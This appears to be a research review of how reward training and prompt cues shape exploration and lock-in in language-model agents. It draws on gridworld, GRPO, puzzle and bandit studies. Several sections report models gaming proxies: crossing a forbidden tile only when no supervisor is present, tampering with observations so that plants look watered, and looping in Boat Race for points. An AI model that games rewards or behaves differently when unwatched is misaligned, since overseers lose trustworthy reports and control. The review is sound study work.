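All four models took the shortcut in Absent Supervisor, the game that deducts points for crossing a tile only while a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini averaged a proxy reward of 28.09 and a hidden reward of 13.39 there. In another game, the agent should water tomatoes but can tamper with what it sees so that every plant looks watered. GPT-5-mini averaged a proxy reward of 13.26 and a hidden reward of 3.41 in that game.

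An agent could also earn a high hidden reward by accident. In one game, a tile may shut the agent down, and a safe agent doesn't try to avoid being interrupted. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 on the hidden measure because it wrongly treated the tile as something to collect and walked into it.

The models weren't trained on the games in these tests, and the prompts gave them no rewards, so the results can't show that a salient reward attracted the models in any of the three senses. Taking the short path to a visible goal is closer to a prepotent response that the models acquired in earlier training.

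### Laps and loops in Boat Race

In Boat Race, the agent should travel clockwise around a ring of eight squares, four of which have arrows. According to *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), the agent loses 1 point for every step and earns 3 for entering an arrow square in the direction of the arrow. The hidden reward is the number of clockwise moves minus the number of anticlockwise ones. An agent can collect these points, the proxy reward, indefinitely without travelling around the ring by repeatedly stepping onto an arrow and back off.

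GPT-5-mini fell into this loop. In the attempt that Çağatan and Zhao show in detail, it moved back and forth between two squares after step 36, although it wrote in its reasoning at steps 39 and 40 that it had been oscillating. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps instead.

| Model | Hidden reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −14.00 | −18.98 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.66 | 9.43 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −9.06 | −19.94 |
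| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 21.96 | 6.82 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 48.42 | 24.07 |

Giving the models more computation made little difference. GPT-5-mini reached a hidden reward of 21.2 at its highest reasoning effort, and Qwen3-235B-Instruct stayed at about −10 even when it could write longer answers.

GPT-5-mini is a poor example of a model that gains proxy reward at the expense of the hidden reward, because it earned less than half as much proxy reward as the model that completed laps. Its loop still looks a lot like a monkey repeatedly reaching at a clear wall.

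The Instruct model without instructions is a weaker example. Çağatan and Zhao call its behaviour a clear exploit, but its proxy reward of −19.94 over 50 steps means that it entered only about ten arrows correctly, and its hidden reward means that it drifted anticlockwise. Telling it to complete laps raised both scores, so it did badly at least partly because it didn't know what to do. However, it still did much worse than the Thinking model, which had no instructions either.

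The reward rule also gives laps and loops the same reward. On a lap, every second square has an arrow, so the agent gets +2, −1, +2, −1 and so on. An agent that steps on and off one arrow gets the same sequence. Over 50 steps, each earns 25 points, which is the most the rule allows, though Çağatan and Zhao estimate the maximum at about 50. The proxy reward would therefore give a model that had tried both no reason to prefer the lap.

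### What training added

Çağatan and Zhao trained four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using GRPO with groups of four attempts, to find out what reward training itself does. The games were Absent Supervisor, Boat Race and two with a single reward. The table gives approximate results for the two larger models in the games with a hidden reward.

| Game and reward | 7B before | 7B after | 14B before | 14B after |
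|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, proxy | −50 | 25 | −63 | 40 |
| Absent Supervisor, hidden | −56 | 10 | −63 | 25 |
| Boat Race, proxy | −24 | 22 | −35 | 22 |
| Boat Race, hidden | −23 | 0 | −29 | 0 |

The 7B results for Absent Supervisor come from two of three runs because the third stalled, and the 14B runs stopped early because of their cost. In the 1.5B and 3B models, hidden reward in Absent Supervisor also stayed near zero while proxy reward rose, and both models learned the same loop in Boat Race.

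The gap between the two rewards thus appeared only after training. Training also raised the hidden reward by a wide margin, because the untrained models were failing at almost everything. Their poor initial performance fits poorly with the idea that initial competence caused the lock-in. So does another result from *Traversing the solution space of neural networks*, in which an ordinary game-playing network trained on the proxy reward alone found the Boat Race loop without a language model's head start.

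A simpler explanation is that laps and loops earn the same reward. If a group contains one full lap and three full loops, all four attempts score the same and comparing them gives GRPO no training signal, so the strategy that is already common stays common. This fits the claim that training keeps the first strategy that earns a reward, but only because the reward doesn't favour the other one.

Island Navigation is a fairer test because its proxy and hidden rewards are the same. The agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water. Most of the trained models learned to head for the water, apparently mistaking it for the goal. Each step loses a point and drowning ends the attempt, so drowning early scores higher than wandering for 50 steps. GRPO therefore reinforced drowning, even though reaching the goal would have scored about 45. One 14B run learned to reach it.

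This is lock-in even by the measure the models trained on, and more exploration could have fixed it. But the strategy they settled on still lost points, just fewer than the others did. Small differences within a group were enough to steer training, as with the tiny prediction reward described earlier.

Training worked well in the fourth game, where the obstacles move between training and testing, so GRPO doesn't always end in a poor strategy.

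Çağatan and Zhao also tried several remedies:

- A variant called GiGPO compares individual actions taken from the same position, so it can give credit for single steps. It made no difference in Absent Supervisor or Island Navigation.
- A prompt that urged the model to consider unexplored areas produced more varied behaviour in Absent Supervisor, until the model found the shortcut and settled on it anyway. Showing it ten past steps instead of two didn't help.
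- An entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01 left the poor strategies in place. At 0.1 the model wrote nonsense.

In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut earns the most reward when the supervisor is away, so the failures there are weak evidence about exploration. The failures in Island Navigation are stronger evidence, because the better route also earns more training reward and neither GiGPO nor the entropy bonus got the models to find it reliably.

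### When good questions stop paying

In a grid game the model can see the whole board, but a model acting as a doctor or support agent has to ask for information. Reward training can weaken this habit too. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, traced the problem to two skills that depend on each other. The model must choose questions that bring out useful facts and update its beliefs from the answers.

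Suppose a model asks a patient which medicines they take, and the answer points to the right diagnosis. If the model ignores the answer and gets the diagnosis wrong, the good question receives no more reward than a useless one, so training does not favour good questions. The model then gets fewer useful answers and less practice at using them. Zou and colleagues call this information self-locking.

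They tested the first half of this loop by keeping a model's questions fixed and having a better reasoner, or a hand-written rule, interpret the answers. Question informativeness then correlated much more strongly with reward than when the model interpreted the answers itself. The questions had been useful, but the model's weak updating had obscured this.

For the second half, they replaced every patient's answer with "Unknown" in MediQ, a diagnosis task. The untrained model's score fell from 41.25 to 30.50, while the trained model's fell about half as much, from 61.00 to 55.50. Training had made the model better at diagnosis and less dependent on the patient's answers. The trained model also kept its first diagnosis more often, with a consistency score of 92.8 compared with 78.7 before training.

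The argument has a mathematical form. Let I be how much a perfect reasoner would learn from the model's questions, measured as the rise in its confidence in the correct answer. Let C be the total of the increases in the model's own confidence in that answer. When both are low, one training step of size η can improve them by at most roughly:

- for I: η × α × C
- for C: η × (β₁ × I + β₂ × C)

The constants α, β₁ and β₂ depend on the task. The first line means that a model which learns half as much from answers can improve its questions at most half as fast. If I and C both start near zero, the limits are tiny, and the theorem gives a minimum number of training steps before the model can escape, but it doesn't show that the model is stuck forever. The theorem also relies on several assumptions about how reward and belief are connected.

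Zou and colleagues then changed how training distributes credit within an attempt while keeping the final reward the same. Their method, AREW, adds a little credit to questions that drew out new information and subtracts a little from those that didn't. If two out of five questions were useful, those two gain a half each and the other three lose a third each, so the adjustments sum to zero. A second version does the same for belief updates.

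On a task that required inferring a user's preferences, Qwen2.5-7B scored 18.33 after ordinary training, 32.00 when AREW adjusted credit for questions alone, and 80.33 when it adjusted credit for both skills. AREW beat ordinary training in 27 of 28 comparisons, but the size of the gains is less certain. The preference score was still 30.3 when the researchers flipped half the labels at random, which should have made the labels worthless.

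One example comes from a simulated telephone company in which either the agent or the customer could carry out repairs. Under ordinary training, a 14B model increasingly told customers to do the work and used its own tools less. This solved some problems early on, but problems that needed the agent's tools remained hard. With AREW, the model kept using its tools, and its average reward after the same 70 training steps was 0.50, compared with 0.20 under ordinary training.

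This is good evidence that lock-in occurs under outcome-reward RL, but it suggests that the strength of the reward is not the cause, because the final reward was the same with and without AREW. Ordinary training had no method for identifying which steps had helped to earn that reward.

### Less exploration, even without a task

If task training narrows exploration in general, it should do so even when there is no task to complete. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) put models in three text environments and gave them 100 steps to find out as much as possible, with no other assignment. It then counted how many of the places, objects and possible actions on a prepared list each model had discovered.

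Training with GRPO on task success alone reduced this coverage from 28.5% to 18.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 22.2% to 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. These are among the few direct measurements of exploration before and after reward training.

Part of the decline occurred because some models stopped exploring sooner. In the household environment ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-7B explored for an average of 36.8 steps before training and 11.8 afterwards. It found fewer things in total but more per step. A model that has learned to finish tasks quickly may stop early, which is a different problem from revisiting what it has already explored. Qwen3-4B, however, explored ALFWorld for longer after training and still discovered slightly less.

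In the trained models' failed attempts at real tasks, 63.4% of actions were repeats, and the models never recovered from an error. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a trained agent kept moving between a fridge and a microwave without completing its task.

Ye and colleagues reduced the problem by mixing in one attempt rewarded for coverage for every five rewarded for completing a task. Repeated actions in failed attempts fell to 24.9%, and the models recovered from about a fifth of their errors. They also did better at the tasks, especially when they could explore first and take notes, a procedure the researchers call Explore-then-Act.

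| Average task success | Task reward only | Mixed rewards | Mixed rewards, exploring first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.4% | 70.9% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.9% | 77.2% | 79.5% |

When models trained only on tasks explored first, their average success fell by about 0.5 to 1 point, probably because their notes contained too little information to be useful.

Mixing the rewards lowers the learning salience of the task reward, since the task reward no longer drives every update. But mixing also teaches exploration directly, so the improvement can't show that the task reward had been too strong.

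### Variety that disappears during training

Several studies have tracked the loss of variety during training. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models, mostly a 0.5B version of Qwen2.5, on four tasks. In one task, the model chose between two options named after professions. At first it gave varied reasons for expecting one to yield more reward than the other. Later it repeated the same phrases and made the same choice. The researchers call this the Echo Trap and think training amplified shortcuts that happened to earn reward.

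In Frozen Lake, a navigation game on slippery ice, the spread of rewards dropped sharply around training step 40, before average reward collapsed around step 90. Training only on the half of the starting positions with the most varied rewards prevented this collapse. Average reward did not collapse in online shopping, where the model did well from the start.

*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, attributes the failure to weak reward differences. It found that a model's reasoning can stay varied on any one problem while becoming interchangeable across problems. Such a model reuses several stock lines of reasoning whatever the question is. Entropy stays high, so the usual check for lost variety does not detect this.

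They explain that training usually combines the reward with terms that keep the model close to its original behaviour or keep its wording varied. When all attempts at a problem earn similar rewards, the reward contributes little to the update, but the other terms affect it as strongly as before, and in the same way whatever the problem is. The model's reasoning therefore gradually loses its connection to the problem.

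To test this, they ranked puzzles in Sokoban, a box-pushing game, by how much the rewards varied between attempts. They then trained four copies of a 3B model, each on a different quarter of the ranking. From the most varied quarter to the least, the models solved 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0% of the puzzles.

If a strong reward signal suppressed useful exploration, the first model should have done worst. But puzzles with varied rewards are also the ones the model sometimes solves, so they provide more successes to learn from as well as larger differences in reward. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

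Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *When Instinct Guides and Insight Grounds*, blame the reasoning step instead. A model that has just written "I need to go to the shelf" will almost certainly go to the shelf. They found that the words that make up the action had lower entropy after reasoning than without it, an effect they call Exploration Contraction.

Leaving out the reasoning hurt models that hadn't been trained with RL. GPT-4o's success rate in ALFWorld, for example, fell from 45.0% to 22.7%. Leaving it out usually helped models trained with GRPO: the 1.5B model rose from 72.8% to 83.6% and the 7B model from 77.6% to 86.8%. The reward was the same with and without reasoning, so its size can't explain the difference.

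Early in training, their remedy has the model choose an action first and then justify it. Later, the model goes back to reasoning before it acts. This raised ALFWorld success from 73% to 83% for the smaller model and from 78% to 86% for the larger one, while an entropy bonus raised it by only four or five points. They suggest that general randomness mostly varies the reasoning, which can still end in the same action. That might also be why Çağatan and Zhao's entropy bonus did so little.

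### The size of the reward

Among these studies, only *RAGEN-2* deliberately compared stronger and weaker reward signals, and it did so by selecting different puzzles. Çağatan and Zhao varied the model, the prompt and how credit was assigned. Zou and colleagues also changed how credit was assigned, and Zhang and Zhang changed the order of reasoning and action. All of these studies found lock-in or a loss of variety under reward training, but none made the tempting reward larger while keeping the better alternative the same.

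Island Navigation would suit such an experiment. Researchers could give a model 1, 5 or 20 points for entering the water, always well below the reward for reaching the goal, and count how many attempts reach the goal during training. They would need an algorithm that preserves the size of rewards, since standard GRPO would cancel much of the difference.

Researchers could also vary whether the model is told about the reward. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses a version of Boat Race whose prompt states the rule and asks the model to maximise its reward. Running the same model with and without those lines would show how much of the looping depends on being told what earns reward.

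### Stronger models

The training experiments used small models that are now old. The largest trained model had 14 billion parameters, and most of these results come from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, which date from 2024. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B are from 2025.

Stronger models explore much more. In Ye and colleagues' task-free test, GPT-4.1 covered 49.3% of the list and Claude Opus 4.5 covered 89.5%. Developers typically use a lot of RL on such models, so reward training doesn't necessarily produce a model that explores little. Its effect may depend on how varied the tasks are and how capable the model already is, but outsiders can't check this without the developers' training records.

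*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 20 text games with unfamiliar rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. The models played each game five or ten times and could keep notes, but the researchers didn't train them. On a normalised scale, the average best score was 80.1 for Claude Opus 5.5, 76.2 for GPT-6 Astra and 34.0 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini's loop in Boat Race is therefore a poor guide to current models.

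Li and colleagues found that agents may stop looking for better strategies once they find one that partly works. The best human players tried more varied sequences of actions and repeated themselves less. The top human player scored 84.3, but the top three averaged 79.1, slightly below Opus 5.5's score.

Agents can also commit too early within a single run. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents choosing between two peers to delegate to often settled on one in the first few of 50 rounds and never reconsidered, even when they had picked the worse peer.

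Some of the lock-in reported in *Learn2Play Bench* came from failure. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, Claude Opus 5 used a method that rewrites its own instructions between attempts. After one combination failed, the method added a rule against many others, including one that would have worked.

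## The view that training makes agents decisive, and that lock-in comes from too few seen successes

A familiar action sometimes fails by bad luck, so abandoning it after one failure is often a mistake, but an agent still needs to switch when the situation has changed. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues built a puzzle world in which they could calculate exactly when to switch, then measured whether outcome-reward RL moved small language models towards that point or away from it. Training made the models more decisive, both in staying with the familiar action and in switching. They stayed locked in to the familiar action only when they had seen the alternative succeed too few times.

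### A key that sometimes fails

In each game, one to three obstacles block the way out of a room, and two tools lie next to each obstacle. For example, a key normally opens a locked chest 80% of the time, and otherwise nothing happens. In some games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the other tool, a hammer, opens the chest. A failed attempt with the key looks the same in both kinds of game. The agent earns 1 point if it gets out within a step limit and nothing if it doesn't.

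Suppose the lock has changed in 5% of games. The key always fails on a changed lock and fails 20% of the time on a normal one. After one failure, the probability that the lock has changed is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2), or 21%. After two failures, 0.2² replaces 0.2 and the probability rises to 57%. After three, it is 87%.

If the agent has one try left and the lock has changed with probability π, the hammer works with probability π and the key with probability 0.8 × (1 − π). The hammer is the better choice once π passes about 44%, so the agent should try the key twice and then switch.

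The researchers trained models from scratch on 9 million games by a scripted player that hedged. It used the hammer with the same probability that the lock had changed, which was 21% after one failure and 57% after two. With one try left after two failures, hedging wins 47% of the time, compared with 57% for always using the hammer.

The models learned to hedge almost exactly as the player did. The researchers then trained them with GRPO, without dividing the scores by the spread of the group's rewards. The last two columns of the table show the probability the models gave to the hammer.

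| How often the rule changes | Failures so far | Probability that it has changed | Better choice | Hammer, before RL | Hammer, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 21% | Key | 22% | 10% |
| 5% | 2 | 57% | Hammer | 56% | 77% |
| 30% | 1 | 68% | Hammer | 67% | 84% |

The key won most of the rewarded games, so training could easily have made the models favour it more. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tried six combinations of group size and reward rule, and the models moved towards the better choice in all of them. On new problems, training closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the original models and the best possible policy. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also cite work in which RL fine-tuning made language models less greedy when choosing between uncertain options.

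This is good evidence against the simplest version of the lock-in view, in which the behavior that earns most of the reward displaces all others. But these models already used the hammer more than half the time after two failures, so training had many successful switches to reinforce.

### When the hammer is rare

To make successful switches scarce, the researchers mixed in games played by a second player, who kept trying the key until it had failed four times. Among decisions after two failures in the training games, 1 in 23 was a switch in the mildest version and 1 in 23,000 in the most extreme.

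In the mildest version, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to switch. When the switch appeared in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it. Training cut the model's already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half, because the key kept winning and the model rarely tried the hammer. The reward for the familiar action therefore does contribute to lock-in when the alternative is rare enough.

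The models faced nine obstacles, each with its own usual tool. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch tools on none of the obstacles, 53 on all nine, and only 19 on some. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned a general rule to try the other tool after the usual one fails, though the researchers didn't look inside the models to confirm this.

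Two runs with identical settings could also end differently, with one model locking in and the other not. A researcher who sees lock-in in a single run therefore can't conclude that the training method always causes it.

### Groups that teach nothing

Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group whose attempts all fail or all succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of n attempts contains both outcomes with probability 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a task that a model solves 5% of the time. A group of 8 attempts has a 34% chance of containing both outcomes, and a group of 32 has an 81% chance.

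Useless groups are common. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) logged 800 groups of four attempts during one training run, and the model could learn nothing from 69% of them. The paper also proves that, for the same average success rate, more groups are useless when problems differ in difficulty. For example, if a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem, half of all groups of two attempts are useless. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest also averages 50%, but all of its groups are useless.

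This can greatly affect accuracy. On school mathematics problems, a version of GRPO that only subtracts the group's mean reached 28.4% accuracy with groups of four and 81.7% with groups of eight. Another variant, which scores attempts differently, reached 73.8% with groups of four. The problem is also easy to miss because, according to *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), the usual loss and accuracy curves look stable while it happens.

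### Counting the winning groups

The model may not learn to use the hammer from a mixed group of successes and failures, because every attempt in the group may have used the key. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues therefore counted the groups in which at least one attempt switched to the hammer and won.

They estimated this count before training. For each problem, they measured the probability q that a single attempt by the original model would switch at the right moment and win. A group of N attempts contains at least one such win with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N, and adding these probabilities over all the groups in a run gives the expected number of winning groups. Across 400 runs, the chance of learning to switch was 10% with about 10 expected winning groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with about 80.

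The count explains why large groups did worse with the same number of attempts. Each run had 102,400 attempts, enough for 25,600 problems in groups of 4 but only 400 in groups of 256. The lock has changed in about 5% of problems, which is 1,280 problems with groups of 4 and 20 with groups of 256. If each attempt at these problems has a 2% chance of winning with the hammer, a run would average about 102 wins with either group size. Those wins would fall in about 99 different groups of 4, but only about 20 groups of 256. Further wins in the same group add little, because the comparison already favours the hammer. In the experiment, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch with groups of 4, 3 of 10 with groups of 64, and 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

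Repeating problems also helps, since each repetition forms a new group. When the researchers showed the same 400 problems eight times instead of once, all 10 runs with groups of 256 learned to switch. Spreading training over more steps without repeating problems made no difference.

No run had learned the switch that appeared in 1 of 232 decisions. When the researchers raised the budget to four or eight times its original size, 15 of 20 runs learned it, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count. With one long run, 9 of 10 models learned to switch, but when the researchers divided the same budget into eight short runs, each starting from the original model, only 3 of 10 learned to switch in any of them.

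These tests nearly separate the two explanations of lock-in, because they supply more successes while a win with the key still earns 1 point. Longer training also produced many more rewarded wins with the key. If those rewards were enough to cause lock-in, longer training should have made it worse.

### More attempts at hard tasks

Pu and colleagues make a similar case with a much larger model. They trained Qwen3-14B on AppWorld, a test in which an agent writes and runs Python code to do everyday tasks in simulated apps. In every round, the model made 32 attempts at each of 90 training tasks, and an attempt earned 1 point only if it passed all the task's checks.

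The average success rate on new tasks rose from 32.4% to 83.2%. On a harder set that included unfamiliar apps, it rose from 19.7% to 66.1%. The same approach, with some settings changed, raised a 9-billion-parameter model's success rate on real software repairs from 31.3% to 47.9%.

Earlier researchers left out the hardest AppWorld tasks because they found that these tasks harmed training. Pu and colleagues argue that the only problem with these tasks was a lack of successful attempts. In their run, groups of attempts with no success disappeared within about ten steps, and the hardest tasks kept producing groups with both successes and failures long after the model had mastered the easy ones. They also retrained the model under a shorter limit on each attempt, changing one thing at a time.

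| Version | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Full method | 79.5% |
| Partial credit for passing some checks | 77.7% |
| Hardest tasks left out | 73.5% |
| No penalty for moving away from the original model | 72.5% |
| Groups of 8 instead of 32 | 63.1% |
| Two updates from each batch of attempts instead of one | 62.1% |

Each version had only one training run. The version with groups of 8 also made a quarter as many attempts in total, so its fall is weaker evidence than it looks that seen successes matter. Pu and colleagues didn't run a comparison with equal total attempts, and they call it the most important open check on their central claim.

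Other results in the table suggest that training can narrow a model's choices even after it has seen many successes. Without the penalty for moving away from the original model, the model learned just as fast for the first half of training, but then its entropy collapsed and it stopped improving. Those who blame reward training for lock-in would expect this result.

Software faults can also hide successes. If a server crash scores zero, a good strategy can look like a bad one. Runs stalled at about 47% before the researchers separated crashes from genuine failures, and comparable runs later reached 73% to 74%. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from removing these false failures.

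The evidence from equal budgets is mixed. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that groups of 5 and 64 attempts led to similar final results on school mathematics, but the small groups needed far less compute, especially on hard problems. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared group sizes in three models, using about 120,000 GPU-hours. The best group size grew with the budget and then levelled off. It levelled off sooner on hard problems because large groups used many attempts on problems the model never solved.

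However, Cheng and colleagues also found that larger groups helped the model solve more of the hard problems at least once. They suggest that progress on one problem can undo progress on another, and that larger groups make progress more even across problems. The puzzle world would probably not show this benefit, because learning to switch at one obstacle helps with all the others.

### Strategies the original model almost never uses

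If a model can only learn from attempts that succeed, it should be practically unable to learn some strategies. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) supports this theoretically, showing that training may need exponentially many steps when the original model is hardly better than random guessing on a problem.

But a model can sometimes build a rare strategy out of common ones. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters by applying one rule at a time, such as turning "ae" into "c" or "bc" into "a". They then used RL to reward it for reducing a long string to the right single letter. On harder problems, applying one rule at a time took more space than the model had.

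The original model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems when given 1,024 tries at each, and none in the two hardest sets. After RL, the model could solve even these hard problems within 16 tries. It had learned to combine steps, such as going from "bae" straight to "a". Its early successes mostly used single rules, and 60% of the training problems were short enough to solve that way. These successes seem to have given it the parts for shortcuts that it had never seen in its original training. The main result also held for Qwen3-4B on a task of simplifying logic circuits.

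Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained the model to imitate its own successful attempts. It improved faster at first but then levelled off, and it learned many invalid shortcuts. Imitation copies everything in a successful attempt, including wrong steps that did no harm. GRPO makes a step less likely if it is more common in failed attempts than in successful ones. Training on successes therefore helps more when it also includes failures at the same problem.

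Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, found a way to start training when a model has no successes. Their puzzles asked a 4-billion-parameter model to program an imaginary factory that sorts robots, and the model failed in all 128 tries. Ordinary GRPO did not help. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. Full solutions stayed below 1% of attempts, but the model now had something to learn from, so they switched back to rewarding only full solutions. The success rate changed little for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

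The long wait and sudden rise resemble the all-or-nothing runs in the puzzle world. Here a more frequent reward helped the model find a new solution, the opposite of what the suppression view would suggest. But partial credit alone soon stopped helping, and the model mastered the puzzles only after the researchers removed that credit.

### Limits of the puzzle world

The threshold of 35 winning groups applies only to this world and this way of training. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues changed the training recipe in twelve ways, and in every case the number of winning groups predicted success better than the number of winning attempts or of distinct problems. But the threshold varied with the recipe, and lower learning rates required two to three times as many winning groups. A formula fitted to the other recipes could not predict the results for lower learning rates or new model sizes.

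The models had at most 85 million parameters and a vocabulary of 108 words. The researchers also tested OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary pre-trained model, on single decisions. After one failure, it switched 95% of the time when its attachment to the usual tool was weak and 74% of the time when it was strong. But it won only 60% of games in which nothing had changed, mostly because it gave invalid replies, so they could not train it on the game.

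The main gap on reward salience is that every win earned 1 point, whichever tool the agent used. The experiment shows that too few successes can cause lock-in even when all rewards are equal, but it can't show whether a larger reward for the key would raise the number of hammer wins a model needs.

### How far this explains the gridworld failures

Island Navigation, in which Çağatan and Zhao's models learned to walk into the water, fits this view well. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model averaged −2.1 points in each of five batches of ten attempts, so it must have reached the water after about two steps. It can't have reached the goal in any attempt, because that would have earned about 45 points. After training, one of three runs reached the goal reliably, a split similar to the one seen in the puzzle world near the threshold.

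In the puzzle world, all failed attempts earn zero, so the model learns nothing from a group of failures. But in Island Navigation, failed attempts earn different scores, so groups of failures taught the model to drown quickly. If researchers instead gave 1 point there for reaching the goal and zero otherwise, they could test whether the expected number of winning groups predicts which runs succeed.

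Absent Supervisor fits this view only in part. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the supervisor is present in half of the attempts, and crossing the tile carries a 30-point penalty, which the hidden reward applies every time. The trained 14-billion-parameter model's hidden reward was about 15 points below its proxy reward, as we would expect if it crossed the tile in every unsupervised attempt. Its proxy reward of about 40 is close to the maximum, so it must usually have taken the longer path when the supervisor was there.

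These figures are approximate, but they are hard to reconcile with Çağatan and Zhao's claim that the models never discovered the safe path. The larger model seems to have found that path and taken it whenever doing so earned more. The 7-billion-parameter model's proxy reward of about 25 suggests that it crossed the tile even under supervision. Seeing more successful detours might have helped it in supervised attempts, but would not have helped in unsupervised ones, where the shortcut earns more.

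Çağatan and Zhao report that their models never tried the policy of completing laps while training in Boat Race, so the expected number of groups with a winning lap would have been close to zero. More laps would not have solved the problem, because laps and loops earn the same proxy reward. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* instead trained ten ordinary game-playing agents on the hidden reward. These agents learned to go round the track, but only after the researchers gave distant rewards less weight than usual.

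## Reward cues in the prompt: how language models persist or switch without further training

Reward training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, but the model can still learn within a conversation from a prompt that records its earlier choices and the reward for each. Experimenters can change only one word or number in that prompt, which makes it easier to distinguish the effect of reward from other effects.

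### The bandit test

The usual test of exploration is the multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly picks among several options with unknown payoffs and sees what each choice earns. The two levers in the first section were a small example. Researchers score the agent by its regret, the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option.

In the main experiment by Austin and colleagues, a model chose ten times among three options worth 75, 50 and 25 points. Always choosing the worst option earns 50 points less per choice than always choosing the best, or 500 less in total. Regret is the model's shortfall from the best possible total divided by 500, so it ranges from 0 to 1, and random choice scores about 0.5.

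They compared the models with UCB1, a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to each option's average reward and picks the option with the highest total. The bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of choices so far and n is the number of times the agent has picked that option. UCB1 tries every option once before it repeats any. In this task it loses 25 points on one of the worse options and 50 on the other, then stays with the best, so its regret is 75/500, or 0.15.

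### Labels that indicate a high reward

The experiment tested the models Qwen3-32B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The prompt listed each option's label, how often the model had chosen it and its average reward. Besides random strings and rank labels, Austin and colleagues tried adjectives such as "phenomenal" and "repulsive", and names that draw on general knowledge, such as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert". The best-sounding name went to the best option when the labels were helpful and to the worst option when they were misleading.

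The table gives regret in the plainest scenario, where the prompt described the task as a bandit problem.

| Labels | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-3.1-32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Ranks, helpful | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Ranks, misleading | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Adjectives, helpful | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Adjectives, misleading | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.15 |

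With random strings, Qwen3-32B did about as well as UCB1. With helpful rank labels, it beat UCB1 because it went straight to the best option. With misleading rank labels, it did worse than random choice and tried only 1.7 of the three options on average.

Following a misleading label isn't unreasonable at first, because a steady 25 points doesn't prove the label wrong until the model has seen another option yield more. The chimpanzees that kept pointing at the larger pile of candy, by contrast, had already seen that this got them the smaller one.

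The labels kept some of their influence on Qwen3-32B even after it was warned that they might be misleading. The warning reduced the model's loss from 395 points to 235, and adding "Make sure to explore" reduced it to 122.5, but UCB1 loses only 75. If the model had simply believed the labels, rather than being attracted to them, the warning should have removed most of the loss.

The warning did not always help, though. In a farming scenario with misleading names for the fields, it raised Qwen3-32B's loss from 137.5 points to 225. It also increased losses when the rank labels were truthful. In the bandit scenario, the model lost no points without the warning, 32.5 with it, and 82.5 when the prompt also instructed it to explore.

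Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was much less biased, perhaps partly because its reasoning had no length limit, while the other two models were limited to 150 tokens (pieces of words). The main exception was a scenario about recommending clothes, where misleading item names raised its regret to 0.56. In one run, for a customer in a cold climate, the model had tried a flannel shirt with a reward of 25 and a midweight T-shirt with a reward of 50, but never the tank top, which had a reward of 75. It wrote that the tank top was "a poor candidate for exploration", and it went back to the flannel shirt once, reasoning that flannel suited the climate better.

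The model locked in because it relied on sensible knowledge about clothes, which the experiment was designed to make wrong, and not because of the reward.

The test with three options may also have been too easy for Gemini. With five options and misleading ranks in the bandit scenario, its regret rose from 0.27 to 0.60, and it tried fewer than three options on average.

### The sign and size of the reward

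Austin and colleagues then changed the payoffs to −25, −50 and −75. The gaps between the options stayed the same, so the best strategy did not change. But Qwen3-32B now tried all three options in every run, and its regret with misleading rank labels fell from 0.79 to 0.17. OLMo's fell from 0.79 to 0.28.

The researchers suggest that models treat rewards as normally positive because people usually write about them that way. On this account, a model treats a loss as a sign that something is wrong, even when every other option would lose more.

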